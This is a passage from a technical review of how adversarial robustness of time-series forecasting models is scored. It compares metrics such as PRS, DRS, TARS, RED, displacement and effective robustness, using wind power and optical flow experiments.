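PGD keeps the input within the budget but has no built-in way to keep the output within bounds. Heinrich and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the loss, equal to 1,000 times the forecast's deviation from the permitted band. This weight is so large that entering the band in effect takes priority over damaging the forecast.

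To score these attacks, they measure the distance from the band with the bounded root mean squared error (BRMSE), which counts only the part of each forecast value that lies outside:

$$\text{BRMSE}_{[a,b]}(\hat{y}) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(a_t - \hat{y}_t,\; \hat{y}_t - b_t,\; 0\big)^2}$$

If the band runs from 0.5 to 0.75 and the forecast is 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95, the first value is 0.1 below the band, the last is 0.2 above it, and the BRMSE is about 0.11. A forecast that stays inside the band has a BRMSE of zero.

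### The formulas

The Performance Robustness Score (PRS) compares the attacked error with the clean error:

$$\text{PRS} = \min\left(\exp\left(1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}(\hat{y}', y)}{\text{RMSE}(\hat{y}, y) + \gamma}\right),\; 1\right)$$

Here $\hat{y}'$ is again the attacked forecast, and $\gamma$ is a tiny constant ($10^{-10}$) that prevents division by zero. The Deformation Robustness Score (DRS) compares the forecast's distances from the target $z$ before and after the attack:

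$$\text{DRS} = \min\left(\exp\left(1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}(\hat{y}, z)}{\text{RMSE}(\hat{y}', z) + \gamma}\right),\; 1\right)$$

The clean forecast's distance is in the numerator this time because a successful attack reduces the distance instead of increasing it. For semi-targeted attacks, the BRMSE replaces both distances.

The two scores fall at matching rates. An attack that doubles the error gives the same PRS as the DRS from an attack that halves the distance to the target:

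| Attacked error as a multiple of clean error | Share of the distance to the target covered | PRS or DRS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 1.25 | 20% | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.37 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.0001 |

Because DRS is capped at 1, an attack that pushes the forecast away from the attacker's target gets the same DRS as one that does nothing. This avoids the large negative values that make averages of targeted RED hard to interpret.

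The Total Adversarial Robustness Score (TARS) is a weighted harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{TARS}_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{\text{PRS}\cdot\text{DRS}}{\beta^2\,\text{PRS} + \text{DRS}}$$

A larger $\beta$ gives DRS more weight relative to PRS, and $\beta = 1$ weights them equally. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model needs high scores on both to get a high TARS. In the opening example, the DRS is 0.60, but the PRS is about 0.00001 because the error grew from 2 to 25. The ordinary average of the two scores would be 0.30, while the TARS is practically zero.

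Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) reported a similar case in a later experiment on sound recordings, in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*. They attacked a network that identifies bird species by comparing a recording with learned examples called prototypes, trying to make the network's internal representation of each recording resemble a randomly chosen prototype. At the largest budget, the DRS was still 0.71, but the PRS was 0.07 and the TARS 0.12. The attack severely damaged classification even though the representations remained well short of the chosen prototypes.

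### The link to RED

The exponent in the PRS is one minus the ratio of attacked to clean error, and the RED of Zhang and colleagues is the same ratio minus one. If both use the same error metric, then apart from the small constants

$$\text{PRS} = \min\big(e^{-\text{RED}},\; 1\big)$$

So PRS depends on clean error in the same way. Model A, whose error rises from 2 to 8, gets a PRS of 0.05. Model B, whose error rises from 10 to 16, gets 0.55, although B's attacked error is twice A's.

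The exponential does make extreme values easier to handle. A few forecasts with tiny clean errors can dominate an average of REDs, whereas a single PRS can shift an average by only a limited amount. But the exponential also gives severe attacks nearly the same score. TimesFM's lowest and highest REDs under PGD, 14.59 and 48.79, would both become a PRS of 0.00.

Heinrich and colleagues point out that any other non-negative cost function can replace the RMSE in these scores. As with RED, the choice affects the result. Using mean squared error instead lowers B's PRS from 0.55 to 0.21.

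DRS doesn't contain the truth, but with a shared target it still favours the model that starts further away. For models C and D, with a true value of 20, a shared target of 30 and an attack that raises each forecast by 3, the scores are:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before and after | 21, 24 | 16, 19 |
| Error before and after | 1, 4 | 4, 1 |
| PRS | 0.05 | 1 |
| Distance to the target before and after | 9, 6 | 14, 11 |
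| DRS | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| TARS | 0.09 | 0.86 |

D's TARS is more than nine times C's. Part of that gap is fair, because the attack happened to make D more accurate. But if D's forecast had started at 24, the attack would have raised its error from 4 to 7 and halved its distance to the target. Its TARS would then be 0.41, still more than four times C's, even though its error would be larger than C's and its forecast closer to the attacker's target.

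### The wind power experiments

Heinrich and colleagues tested two kinds of network that forecast wind power for each of the next eight hours. The first is a recurrent network for single farms, called a long short-term memory network (LSTM). It uses the farm's power output over the past 12 hours and the wind speed forecast for each hour ahead. They trained one LSTM for each of ten farms in Australia. The second is a convolutional neural network (CNN), a design common in image recognition, which forecasts wind power for Germany from maps of forecast wind speed. They trained eight CNNs, each on a different period between 2019 and 2021.

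The attacker could change only the wind speeds, each by up to 0.15 standard deviations, or about half a metre per second. On the power curve of the Enercon E-115, a common turbine in Germany, such a change should never alter the output by more than 10% of rated power. PGD ran for 100 steps. The weak baseline was the most damaging of 100 random noise draws.

The targeted attacks used four fixed patterns: rising, falling, constant and zigzag power. The zigzag tests how arbitrarily an attacker can shape the forecast and isn't meant to be realistic. The semi-targeted attacks used four bands, each covering a quarter of the range from zero to full capacity.

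Finally, they repeated everything with adversarially trained versions of both networks. At each training step, they attacked the training data with untargeted PGD and trained the networks only on the altered inputs.

The untargeted results were as follows, with RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity:

| Model | Clean RMSE | RMSE under PGD | PRS under PGD | RMSE under noise | PRS under noise |
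|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 12.90 | 15.30 | 0.79 | 13.01 | 0.96 |
| LSTM, adversarially trained | 13.24 | 14.99 | 0.84 | 13.29 | 0.98 |
| CNN | 5.24 | 46.18 | 0.05 | 5.22 | 0.93 |
| CNN, adversarially trained | 6.22 | 7.77 | 0.82 | 6.21 | 0.99 |

The turbine's power curve offers a way to check the CNN's robustness without using its clean error. The ordinary CNN's forecasts moved by at least 41% of capacity on average, about four times what the change in wind could justify. Adversarial training removed nearly all of this weakness and raised the clean error by about one point. It helped the LSTM much less, because the LSTM had little of this weakness to begin with.

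For attacks with a target or a band, the scores were:

| Attacker's goal | LSTM: TARS | CNN: DRS | CNN: PRS | CNN: TARS | Trained CNN: DRS | Trained CNN: PRS | Trained CNN: TARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Falling | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Constant | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Zigzag | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
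| Band 0–25% | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Band 25–50% | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Band 50–75% | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Band 75–100% | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

For the four fixed patterns, adversarial training raised the CNN's TARS from at most 0.01 to 0.69–0.79, and the LSTM's from 0.86–0.90 to 0.90–0.93. An attacker could make the CNN without adversarial training forecast nearly anything, including the zigzag.

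The trained CNN shows why a second score is useful. When the attacker aimed for the highest band, the DRS was 0.89, so the forecasts moved only slightly closer to that band. But the PRS was 0.61, which corresponds to an error about one and a half times its clean level. Most of this harm would not have been visible from the DRS alone.

### Forecasts that start inside the band

The ordinary CNN has a DRS of 0.59 for the lowest band, but its other DRS values are all 0.18 or lower. The high score probably comes from forecasts that were already inside the band before the attack, rather than from robustness. Such a forecast has a clean BRMSE of zero, so the formula gives it a DRS of 1 whatever the attacker does. Wind power across Germany is often below a quarter of capacity, so many forecasts probably started in the lowest band.

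A small difference in the clean forecast can therefore change the DRS from 0 to 1. With a band from 25% to 50%, a flat forecast of 24% that the attacker raises to 26% gets a DRS of 0, because the attack has covered the whole distance to the band. A flat forecast that starts at 26% gets a DRS of 1, even though the attacker's goal is met in both cases.

The forecasts of two models with different clean errors will often start on different sides of a bound, and this alone can make their semi-targeted scores differ. Excluding the forecasts that already satisfy the bounds, much as researchers exclude images that a classifier gets wrong before the attack, would mean comparing the two models on different forecasts.

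### The untargeted attack was not the worst

For any single forecast, a larger error means a lower PRS, so a perfect untargeted search should produce the lowest PRS of all the attacks with the same budget. The untargeted attack does give the lowest PRS for the LSTM; for the trained CNN, however, it gives 0.82, while seven of the eight attacks with a target or a band give less, down to 0.61.

So the untargeted search must have missed many of the most damaging perturbations, and the RMSE of 7.77% understates what an attacker with this budget could do. One possible reason is that PGD without a random start pushes each forecast further in the direction it is already wrong. If a forecast for a calm day is slightly too low, PGD pushes it towards zero, though it has little room to fall, while an attacker aiming for the highest band pushes it up. The CNN was also trained on this untargeted attack,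 so it may resist those perturbations better than others.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) also combines targeted success with loss of performance in a composite score for models of tabular data. One version of the score averages over all attack methods, and the other covers only the strongest threat. A similar worst-case score would help here. If each wind power model is scored by its lowest PRS under any attack, the LSTM gets 0.79 and the trained CNN 0.61, whereas under the untargeted attack alone the trained CNN seemed slightly more robust.

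### Two different tasks

Even with the strongest attack, comparing the LSTM with the CNN is not a controlled experiment. The models forecast different quantities in different countries and years. The LSTM's attacker controls eight wind speeds but can't change the power measurements, which tie the forecast to the farm's recent output. The CNN's attacker controls 42,500 values for each hour of the forecast. Heinrich and colleagues suspect that this large number of inputs explains the CNN's weakness, but the experiment can't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

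The clean errors also differ because of the task. Wind power is easier to predict for a whole country than for one farm because local errors partly cancel. PRS divides by the clean error, so the same added error lowers the score more when the clean error is smaller. If an attack added three percentage points to the error of both ordinary models, the PRS would be 0.79 for the LSTM and 0.56 for the CNN. The CNN's collapse under PGD was far too large for this effect to explain, but the effect matters for close comparisons such as the one between the LSTM and the trained CNN.

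### Scoring each forecast before averaging

Heinrich and colleagues calculated the scores for each forecast, averaged them within each test data set, and then averaged over the ten farms or the eight German periods. The order of these steps affects the results.

Calculating the PRS directly from the published mean errors gives 0.83 for the LSTM under untargeted PGD and 0.78 for the trained CNN. The published scores are 0.79 and 0.82, which rank the two models in the opposite order. The trained CNN's score also had a standard deviation of 0.08 across test periods, so neither ranking is reliable.

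Averaging the PRS over individual forecasts can give a lower or higher score than computing it from the mean errors. The score is lower if some forecasts have very small clean errors. Suppose a model's clean errors on two forecasts are 2 and 20, and an attack adds 3 to each. The PRS is 0.22 for the first forecast and 0.86 for the second, with a mean of 0.54, while the mean errors of 11 and 14 give 0.76. The score is higher if the damage falls on a few forecasts. If ten forecasts each have a clean error of 6 and an attack raises one of those errors to 21, the mean PRS is 0.91, while the mean errors give 0.78. The first effect would explain the LSTM's results and the second would explain the trained CNN's, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm this.

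The ordinary CNN is an extreme case, since its mean errors imply a PRS of about 0.0004, less than a hundredth of the published average of 0.05. Most of that average must therefore come from a minority of forecasts that the attack damaged much less. The targeted results are just as lopsided, with at least three quarters of the forecasts for each of the four patterns having a TARS below 0.00000045. A forecast scores that low only if its error grew more than fifteenfold or the attack covered over 93% of the distance to its target.

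The average of a harmonic mean such as TARS is never higher than the harmonic mean of the averages. For the band from 25% to 50%, the trained CNN's average DRS of 0.54 and PRS of 0.64 would combine to 0.59, but its published TARS is 0.46. The attacker tended to reach the band on some forecasts and do the most damage on others, and a low value of either score pulls down the TARS for that forecast. Readers therefore can't use the average DRS and PRS to calculate what the published TARS would be for a different $\beta$.

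The cap at 1 has its clearest effect in the noise results. Noise slightly lowered the ordinary CNN's mean error, from 5.24% to 5.22%, yet the PRS was 0.93, which suggests mild damage. For example, if noise raises one forecast's error from 5 to 5.7 and lowers another's from 5 to 4.3, the mean error doesn't change. But the first forecast's PRS is 0.87 and the second's is capped at 1, so the average PRS is 0.93.

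Ignoring improvements makes sense for an attacker who can choose the noise, since he would discard any that helps the model. In this experiment he had already chosen the worst of 100 draws for each forecast, so the mean error can only have fallen if, for many forecasts, even the worst draw improved the prediction. Random changes spread over thousands of map points probably shift the CNN's forecast by nearly the same small amount in every draw, and that shift helps or harms depending on whether the clean forecast was too high or too low.

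## Measures that do not divide by the model's own clean error

RED and PRS both divide by the model's clean error, so a model can score better because its forecasts were worse before the attack. Reporting the attacked error on its own removes that advantage. The attacked error is also the figure that matters most to someone choosing a model, at least if the attacker alters every input.

### Attacked error when attacks are rare

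Most of the inputs that a deployed forecaster receives are probably clean. If an attacker alters a share $p$ of them, the model's average error is

$$(1-p)\cdot\text{clean error} + p\cdot\text{attacked error}$$

On the Jena weather data, PGD raises TimesFM's error from 0.05 to about 1.95 and Moirai's from 0.21 to about 0.34. Moirai has the lower error under attack, but TimesFM has the lower average error across all forecasts if the attacker reaches fewer than about 9% of them. Under SimBA, TimesFM has the lower error both before and after the attack, so its average is lower whatever share of the forecasts the attacker reaches.

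An attacker may not attack at random, though. Someone who alters forecasts only on days when power is scarce can do a lot of damage with few attacks, so the user should then weight each error by the damage it does.

For measuring sensitivity, attacked error has the drawback described earlier, that it includes the error the model already had.

### Displacement

A measure of sensitivity can ignore the true labels. In *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021) postulate that a classifier's robustness is a separate property from its accuracy, and that robustness depends only on the model and the problem, not on the algorithm used to test it. Their basic measure is the probability that a random perturbation of an input leaves the predicted label unchanged, whether or not that label was correct.

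Displacement, the measure for an operator watching for manipulation, is the closest counterpart in forecasting.

Robustness and accuracy can be measured separately and combined later. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate, and perturbations leave the true label unchanged 99% of the time and the predicted label unchanged 95% of the time. Tibo and colleagues prove that its accuracy on perturbed inputs is then at least 84%, because changes to the true and predicted labels can lower it by at most 1 and 5 percentage points respectively. Similarly, the triangle inequality guarantees that a forecaster's error under attack is no larger than its clean error plus the displacement.

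Researchers already use displacement for optical flow, the task of estimating how each point in a video moves from one frame to the next. The output is continuous, as in forecasting. Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, define adversarial robustness as the average distance between the attacked and the clean output under a fixed budget. They don't compare the attacked output with the true motion because that would measure accuracy, which they want to report separately, and because altering the frames changes the true motion in an unknown way. The second reason matters less in forecasting, where a false reading doesn't change the future.

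They compared their attack with an earlier one that places a coloured patch in the video. In each case, they trained a single perturbation on many frames and applied it to new ones. The displacements, in pixels, were:

| Network | Patch attack | Attack on the whole frame |
|---|---|---|
| SpyNet | 1.38 | 2.25 |
| PWCNet | 1.37 | 2.99 |
| FlowNet2 | 0.99 | 3.29 |
| GMA | 0.95 | 3.81 |
| RAFT | 0.76 | 3.52 |

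The order of the networks almost reverses between the two attacks. SpyNet's output moves the most under the patch and the least under the other attack. The second postulate of Tibo and colleagues is about this situation. Each value is only a lower bound on how far an attacker can move the network's output, so the larger value in each row is the better estimate.

Schmalfuss and colleagues fitted a separate perturbation to each pair of frames. RAFT and GMA were the most accurate networks and among the easiest to displace, while SpyNet was the least accurate and the hardest to displace. The researchers interpreted this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The choice of target may also have contributed, because the attack tried to make the network predict no motion. If the attack succeeds completely, the displacement equals the amount of motion in the clean output, so it is smaller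 for a network that predicts little motion.

### The constant forecaster

A forecaster that always outputs the same number has a displacement of zero under every attack. Tibo and colleagues accept the equivalent result for classifiers and build it into their first postulate. The result is a problem because any model can lower its displacement by moving its forecasts towards a constant.

In this example, the true values are 10 and 30, and model G forecasts 12 and 28. An attacker who knows the true values can shift each of G's forecasts by 4. The second model averages G's forecasts with the constant 20, which halves any shift.

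| | G | G averaged with 20 | Always 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean forecasts | 12, 28 | 16, 24 | 20, 20 |
| Clean error | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Displacement | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Attacked error | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| RED | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

Averaging a model's forecasts with a constant improves displacement, added error and RED but makes the forecasts less accurate both with and without an attack. The constant forecaster also gets a perfect 1 on PRS, DRS and TARS, and only its clean and attacked errors show that it forecasts poorly.

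Real forecasters can behave similarly. *TimeSynth* (2026) tests models on cyclical signals whose frequencies move away from those in the training data. The linear models look stable as the shift grows, but they place the cycles just as badly when there is no shift. *TimeSynth* attributes their apparent robustness to a collapse into trivial dynamics.

But low accuracy doesn't guarantee a small displacement. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) measured how far 20 kinds of image corruption, such as rain, blur and noise, moved the output of nine optical flow networks. SpyNet's clean error was 4.16 pixels and RAFT's was 1.48. Averaged over the four kinds of noise, SpyNet's output moved by 2.2 pixels and RAFT's by 6.8. But when the contrast changed, SpyNet's output moved by 8.2 pixels and RAFT's by only 1.3. So a small displacement under one corruption isn't a sign that the network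 ignores its input in general.

Oei and colleagues print the clean error in the same table as the displacement, which seems the best protection against the constant forecaster. However, comparing models on two numbers often gives no single winner. In the table above, none of the three models beats another on both measures.

A second weakness is that displacement ignores whether the output moved towards the truth or away from it. It also penalises a model for responding correctly to a real change in the scene. Oei and colleagues point out that rain is a nuisance to a self-driving car but may be part of the scene for a video editor, so they report each corruption separately.

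### Scaling by a naive forecast

Errors on different series need a common scale before anyone can average them, and that scale can come from a simple baseline rather than the model under test. A seasonal naive forecast, for example, repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle, so next Monday's forecast is last Monday's value. In 2006, Hyndman and Koehler proposed dividing a model's mean absolute error by the average error of a naive forecast on the training data. The GIFT-Eval benchmark reports errors relative to those of a seasonal naive forecast.

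For an attacked forecast $\hat{y}'$, the scaled error is

$$\frac{\text{MAE}(\hat{y}', y)}{\text{MAE}_{\text{naive}}}$$

The denominator is the same for every model, so inaccuracy does not make a model look more robust. If the naive error is 4, the attack raises model A's scaled error from 0.5 to 2 and model B's from 2.5 to 4, an increase of 1.5 for both. A model with a scaled error of 1 is no better than copying the last cycle. B was already above 1 before the attack, and the attack pushed A above it. NMAE has no such reference point, so the clean NMAEs of 0.91 to 1.43 on cloud monitoring could mean that the models are poor or that the series is hard to predict. A naive forecast would help to tell which.

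As with NMAE, the choice of denominator matters only when a researcher averages over several series, because it determines how much each one counts. In this example, an attack adds error to models H and K on two series:

| | Added error on series 1 (naive error 2) | Added error on series 2 (naive error 20) | Plain average | Average after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model H | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.125 |
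| Model K | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

H seems more affected than K without scaling, but less affected with it. The two averages weight the series differently, but neither depends on how accurate H and K were before the attack. RED would have weighted the series by H's clean errors in H's row and by K's clean errors in K's row.

Naive scaling fails on series where the naive forecast is almost perfect. If a shop sells nothing for weeks, repeating last week's sales gives an error of zero, and a single such series can dominate the average. The denominator should also come from unaltered data. If the researcher computes it from the attacked input, the attack raises the naive error along with the model's error and looks weaker than it was.

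The attacked naive forecast is still useful as an alternative to the model. It copies one past value per step, so an attacker who can change each input by at most $e$ can move the forecast by at most $e$. The same attacker can move the linear forecaster with weights 3, −2 and 1 by up to $6e$. If $e$ is 0.5 in the example with a naive error of 4, the naive forecast's attacked error is at most 4.5. Model A's attacked error is 8, so a user who expected frequent attacks would do better to copy last week's values.

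Oei and colleagues also start from the change in the output divided by the change in the input. They drop the denominator because they adjusted their corruptions to alter the images by similar amounts. The denominator is still needed when comparing different budgets.

### Testing only what the model got right

Researchers often attack a classifier only on the inputs that it labels correctly, as Guo and colleagues did with SimBA. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, define the attack success rate as the share of those inputs that the attack turns into mistakes. It follows that

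$$\text{attacked accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

A classifier with 90% clean accuracy and a 40% attack success rate has an attacked accuracy of 54%, as does one with 60% clean accuracy and a 10% attack success rate. A user who expects constant attacks has no reason to prefer either, but a researcher studying sensitivity would distinguish them because the first lost four times as large a share of its correct answers.

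However, the two success rates come from different images. The better classifier's rate includes difficult images that the weaker one got wrong, which are left out of the weaker one's rate. If difficult images are easier to attack, the better classifier looks more fragile than it would on the same images. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) checked for this. It attacked 18 classifiers on a common set of 1,000 images, leaving out each model's own mistakes, then repeated the experiment on the 327 images that all 18 had labelled correctly, with consistent results. A shared subset makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves mostly easy images, and the weakest model limits its size.

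Some studies divide attacked accuracy by clean accuracy without tracking individual inputs. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, use this ratio and warn that a model with random outputs would score a perfect 1. They therefore compare scores only between models of similar clean accuracy.

Tracking each input makes it possible to detect a random guesser. With 100 classes, as in the data of Laugros and colleagues, a guesser is right 1% of the time both before and after the images change, so the ratio of the two accuracies is 1. But it is right again on only 1% of the images it first guessed correctly, so the success rate is 99%. Neither measure detects a classifier that always outputs the same class, because it is right on exactly the same images each time.

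Attacked accuracy and the ratio of attacked to clean accuracy can rank serious models differently too. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compares standard image classifiers with CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. With a ResNet-50, clean accuracy was 76.1% for the standard model and 59.9% for CLIP. Under a one-step gradient attack built on a substitute model, these fell to 54.4% and 53.2%. The standard model was slightly ahead on attacked accuracy, but it kept about 71% of its clean accuracy, while CLIP kept about 89%. These ratios are approximate because the attacked accuracies come from a sample of 1,000 images. When the attacker instead searched by querying each model directly, the accuracies were 57.9% and 30.5%, and the standard model was ahead on both measures.

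### A tolerance for forecasts

To use the same method, a forecaster needs a tolerance, the largest error that still counts as a good forecast. The share of forecasts within tolerance under attack is then the share within tolerance before the attack, multiplied by the share of those that stay within tolerance under attack. The tolerance should depend on how the forecast is used. A grid operator, for example, could set it to the amount of reserve power ready to cover a shortfall.

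As with the success counts discussed earlier, the result depends on the threshold. An attacker who knows the truth raises the errors of models C and D by 3 each, from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 7:

| Tolerance | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attack succeeds | Not tested |
| 5 | Survives | Attack succeeds |
| 8 | Survives | Survives |

Including only forecasts that were within the tolerance before the attack doesn't make the comparison independent of clean error. The attack moved both forecasts equally far, but at a tolerance of 5, C survives because it started further inside the limit. Counting this in C's favor seems reasonable for a user, who benefits from the extra margin, but it doesn't isolate sensitivity to the attack. A researcher can plot the surviving share against the tolerance and report the number of forecasts behind each point.

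The tolerance also has to mean the same thing for every model. Su and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it won by a fixed margin in the classifier's internal scores. At a large margin, attacks on one small network almost never succeeded, although it was among the most vulnerable networks by the size of perturbation needed to fool it. The range of internal scores differs between networks, so the same margin was harder to reach on some. A tolerance based on each forecaster's own prediction interval would have a similar flaw, since more attacks would fail against a model with wider intervals.

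Optical flow already has a threshold of one pixel, which Oei and colleagues apply to displacement rather than to error. Averaged over all corruptions, GMFlow's output moved by 2.98 pixels, the second-smallest displacement of the nine networks, but 41% of its output moved by more than one pixel, the largest share. FlowNet2's output moved by 7.01 pixels on average, but only 19% of it moved by more than one pixel, the second-smallest share. The rankings differ because GMFlow's output had many small changes, while FlowNet2's had a few very large ones. A forecast user who can tolerate errors up to a limit would want the share above the threshold, while one for whom every unit of error matters would want the average.

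### Distance from a trend line

The last approach estimates how much a model's clean accuracy would lead one to expect under altered conditions and scores only the difference. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call this effective robustness. They developed it for natural distribution shift, in which the test images are unaltered but come from a different source, and not for attacks. For a classifier $f$,

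$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy on the usual test images, $\text{acc}_2$ is the accuracy on the new ones, and $\beta$ is a trend fitted to models without any special protection.

Two models illustrate the need for effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the new images minus the accuracy the trend predicts from its starting accuracy. One falls from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new images, but it lost 14 points where the first lost 5. If the trend predicts 68% for a model that starts at 80% and 79% for one that starts at 90%, the effective robustness is 7 points for the first and −3 for the second.

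For forecasters the sign changes, because a lower error is better:

$$\rho = \beta(\text{clean error}) - \text{attacked error}$$

If the trend for attacked error is 3 plus 1.5 times the clean error, model A should have an attacked error of 6 and model B one of 18. Their actual errors are 8 and 16, so A scores −2 and B scores 2. If the trend is instead 6 plus half the clean error, the predictions are 7 and 11, and the scores become −1 and −5, which reverses the order of the two models even though the models and the attack are the same.

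Added error and RED also depend on a line. Ranking models by added error is the same as ranking them by their distance from a line with a slope of 1. Ranking them by the ratio of attacked to clean error, and hence by RED, is the same as ranking them by their distance from such a line when both errors are on a logarithmic scale. Both measures therefore assume how attacked error normally depends on clean error, while effective robustness estimates it from data, which is an advantage if the data are good enough.

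#### The number of models

Taori and colleagues fitted their trend to 78 standard classifiers. Zhang and colleagues report attack results for only six forecasters, or four under PGD, and with so few points a single model can determine the line. For births in the United States under SimBA, a straight line fitted to the six estimated points predicts an attacked error of 0.34 for TabPFN-TS. This is close to the actual 0.35, mainly because including TabPFN-TS in the fit moves the line towards it. If TabPFN-TS is left out, the prediction falls to 0.21, and the model looks much more fragile than expected.

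The second prediction extends the line far beyond the data, because the other five models have clean errors of 0.02 to 0.04 and TabPFN-TS has 0.10. Effective robustness can compare models fairly only where their clean errors overlap with those of the models that define the trend.

Related models also provide less evidence of a trend than the same number of independent models. Across 18 classifiers, Su and colleagues found that the perturbation needed to fool a model shrank almost in proportion to the logarithm of its error rate. But networks from the same design family had similar robustness, so the 18 points aren't fully independent. Several sizes of one forecasting model would have the same problem.

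#### The shape of the trend

Taori and colleagues tested four new data sets in this way. Clean accuracy explained 95% or more of the variation in accuracy on the new images for three of them, and 83% for the fourth. They fitted the lines after converting accuracies to a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

On one further data set, the trend needed two joined line segments instead of a single line. This data set consists of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than that network scored close to chance on it, while the scores of more accurate models rose steeply with accuracy.

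The relationship between clean and attacked error may also bend for forecasters. As shown earlier, if an attacker pushes a linear forecast by 3 in a random direction, the average attacked error is the larger of 3 and the clean error. Models with clean errors of 1, 3 and 5 therefore have attacked errors of 3, 3 and 5. A straight line fitted to these points predicts attacked errors of about 2.7, 3.7 and 4.7. The middle model looks more robust than expected and the other two look less robust, although the attacker can shift all three forecasts equally far.

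The trend can reverse with the type of disturbance. Schmalfuss and colleagues found that attacks shifted the predictions of more accurate optical flow networks further. Under the corruptions that Oei and colleagues tested, more accurate networks tended to be more stable on average, but the relation was weak and curved. A trend fitted under one attack or budget may therefore be useless for another.

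#### Good scores for poor models

The constant forecaster can still score well on effective robustness. If its clean error is 12, its attacked error is also 12, while the trend of 3 plus 1.5 times the clean error predicts 21, so it scores 9. A model can also beat the trend by losing accuracy on clean data, even if it gains none on altered data, so Taori and colleagues also check whether a protected model does better there than its unprotected version.

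Training data can also distort the score. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP had high effective robustness on natural shifts, but that overlap between its training data and the test images may explain part of this. In attacks on forecasters, overlap would probably have the opposite effect. As with RED, a foundation model that has already seen the test series could look more fragile than it is, because its low clean error lowers the attacked error that the trend predicts.

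The fault tests by Zhao and colleagues come closer to meeting these conditions than any attack study discussed here, because all 21 forecasters received the same pairs of clean and faulty inputs. But a trend in those results would describe robustness to failing sensors, so an attack study would need its own trend.

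## Attack strength, perturbation budgets and averaging

Attacked error, displacement and RED all depend on the attacker's budget, which is how much of the input it may change, and on how well the attack algorithm searches within that budget. A tighter budget or a weaker algorithm makes every model look more robust, but not by the same factor, so a ranking can reflect the test settings rather than differences between the models. Averaging the results differently can also change the ranking.

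### The share and size of the changes

When the attacker may change only a share $r < 1$ of the input values, Zhang and colleagues alter the most recent ones, because they found that the values closest in time to the forecast are usually the most sensitive.

Which of two models is more sensitive to an attack can depend on how many inputs the attacker can change. Suppose a linear forecaster P gives a weight of 3 to the newest of four readings and ignores the rest, while Q gives each reading a weight of 1.5. An attacker who can change only the newest reading, by up to 1, can shift P's forecast by 3 and Q's by 1.5. If the attacker can change all four readings by up to 1 each, the largest shift in P's forecast is still 3, but the largest shift in Q's is 6.

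The position of the changes matters for real models too. Moirai was sensitive at the same few positions across data sets, possibly because it reads its input in blocks. An attack confined to the latest quarter of the input would miss any sensitive positions earlier in the input.

The size limit $\epsilon$ needs a scale, since a change of 1 means something different for births than for wind speed. Zhang and colleagues multiply $\epsilon$ by the variance of the input:

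$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon \cdot \text{var}(x)$$

When the budget is $\epsilon$ times the variance, multiplying a series by $k$ multiplies its standard deviation by $k$ but the budget by $k^2$, because variance has squared units. For an electricity load with a standard deviation of 2 megawatts and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the budget is 2 megawatts, or one standard deviation. In kilowatts, the same load has a standard deviation of 2,000 and a variance of 4,000,000, so the budget becomes 2,000,000 kilowatts, or a thousand standard deviations. Replacing the variance with the standard deviation would give the same physical limit in either unit.

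This probably didn't affect the experiments. PGD took 300 steps of 0.05, so it could move each value by at most 15. About 10,000 babies are born in the United States each day, so a change of 15 could hardly have multiplied TimesFM's error by 31, as the attack did. Either the code rescaled the steps or, more likely, it attacked series already scaled to a variance of about 1. At that scale the variance and the standard deviation are about equal, so the budgets run from a quarter of a standard deviation to a whole one. The largest budget allows a change of a whole standard deviation in every reading, which is hardly subtle, and the published averages include it.

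If the code did apply the variance to raw data, the budget on any one series would still be the same for all models. But comparisons between data sets would mean little, because the attack would be far stronger on series with large values.

### One change per reading

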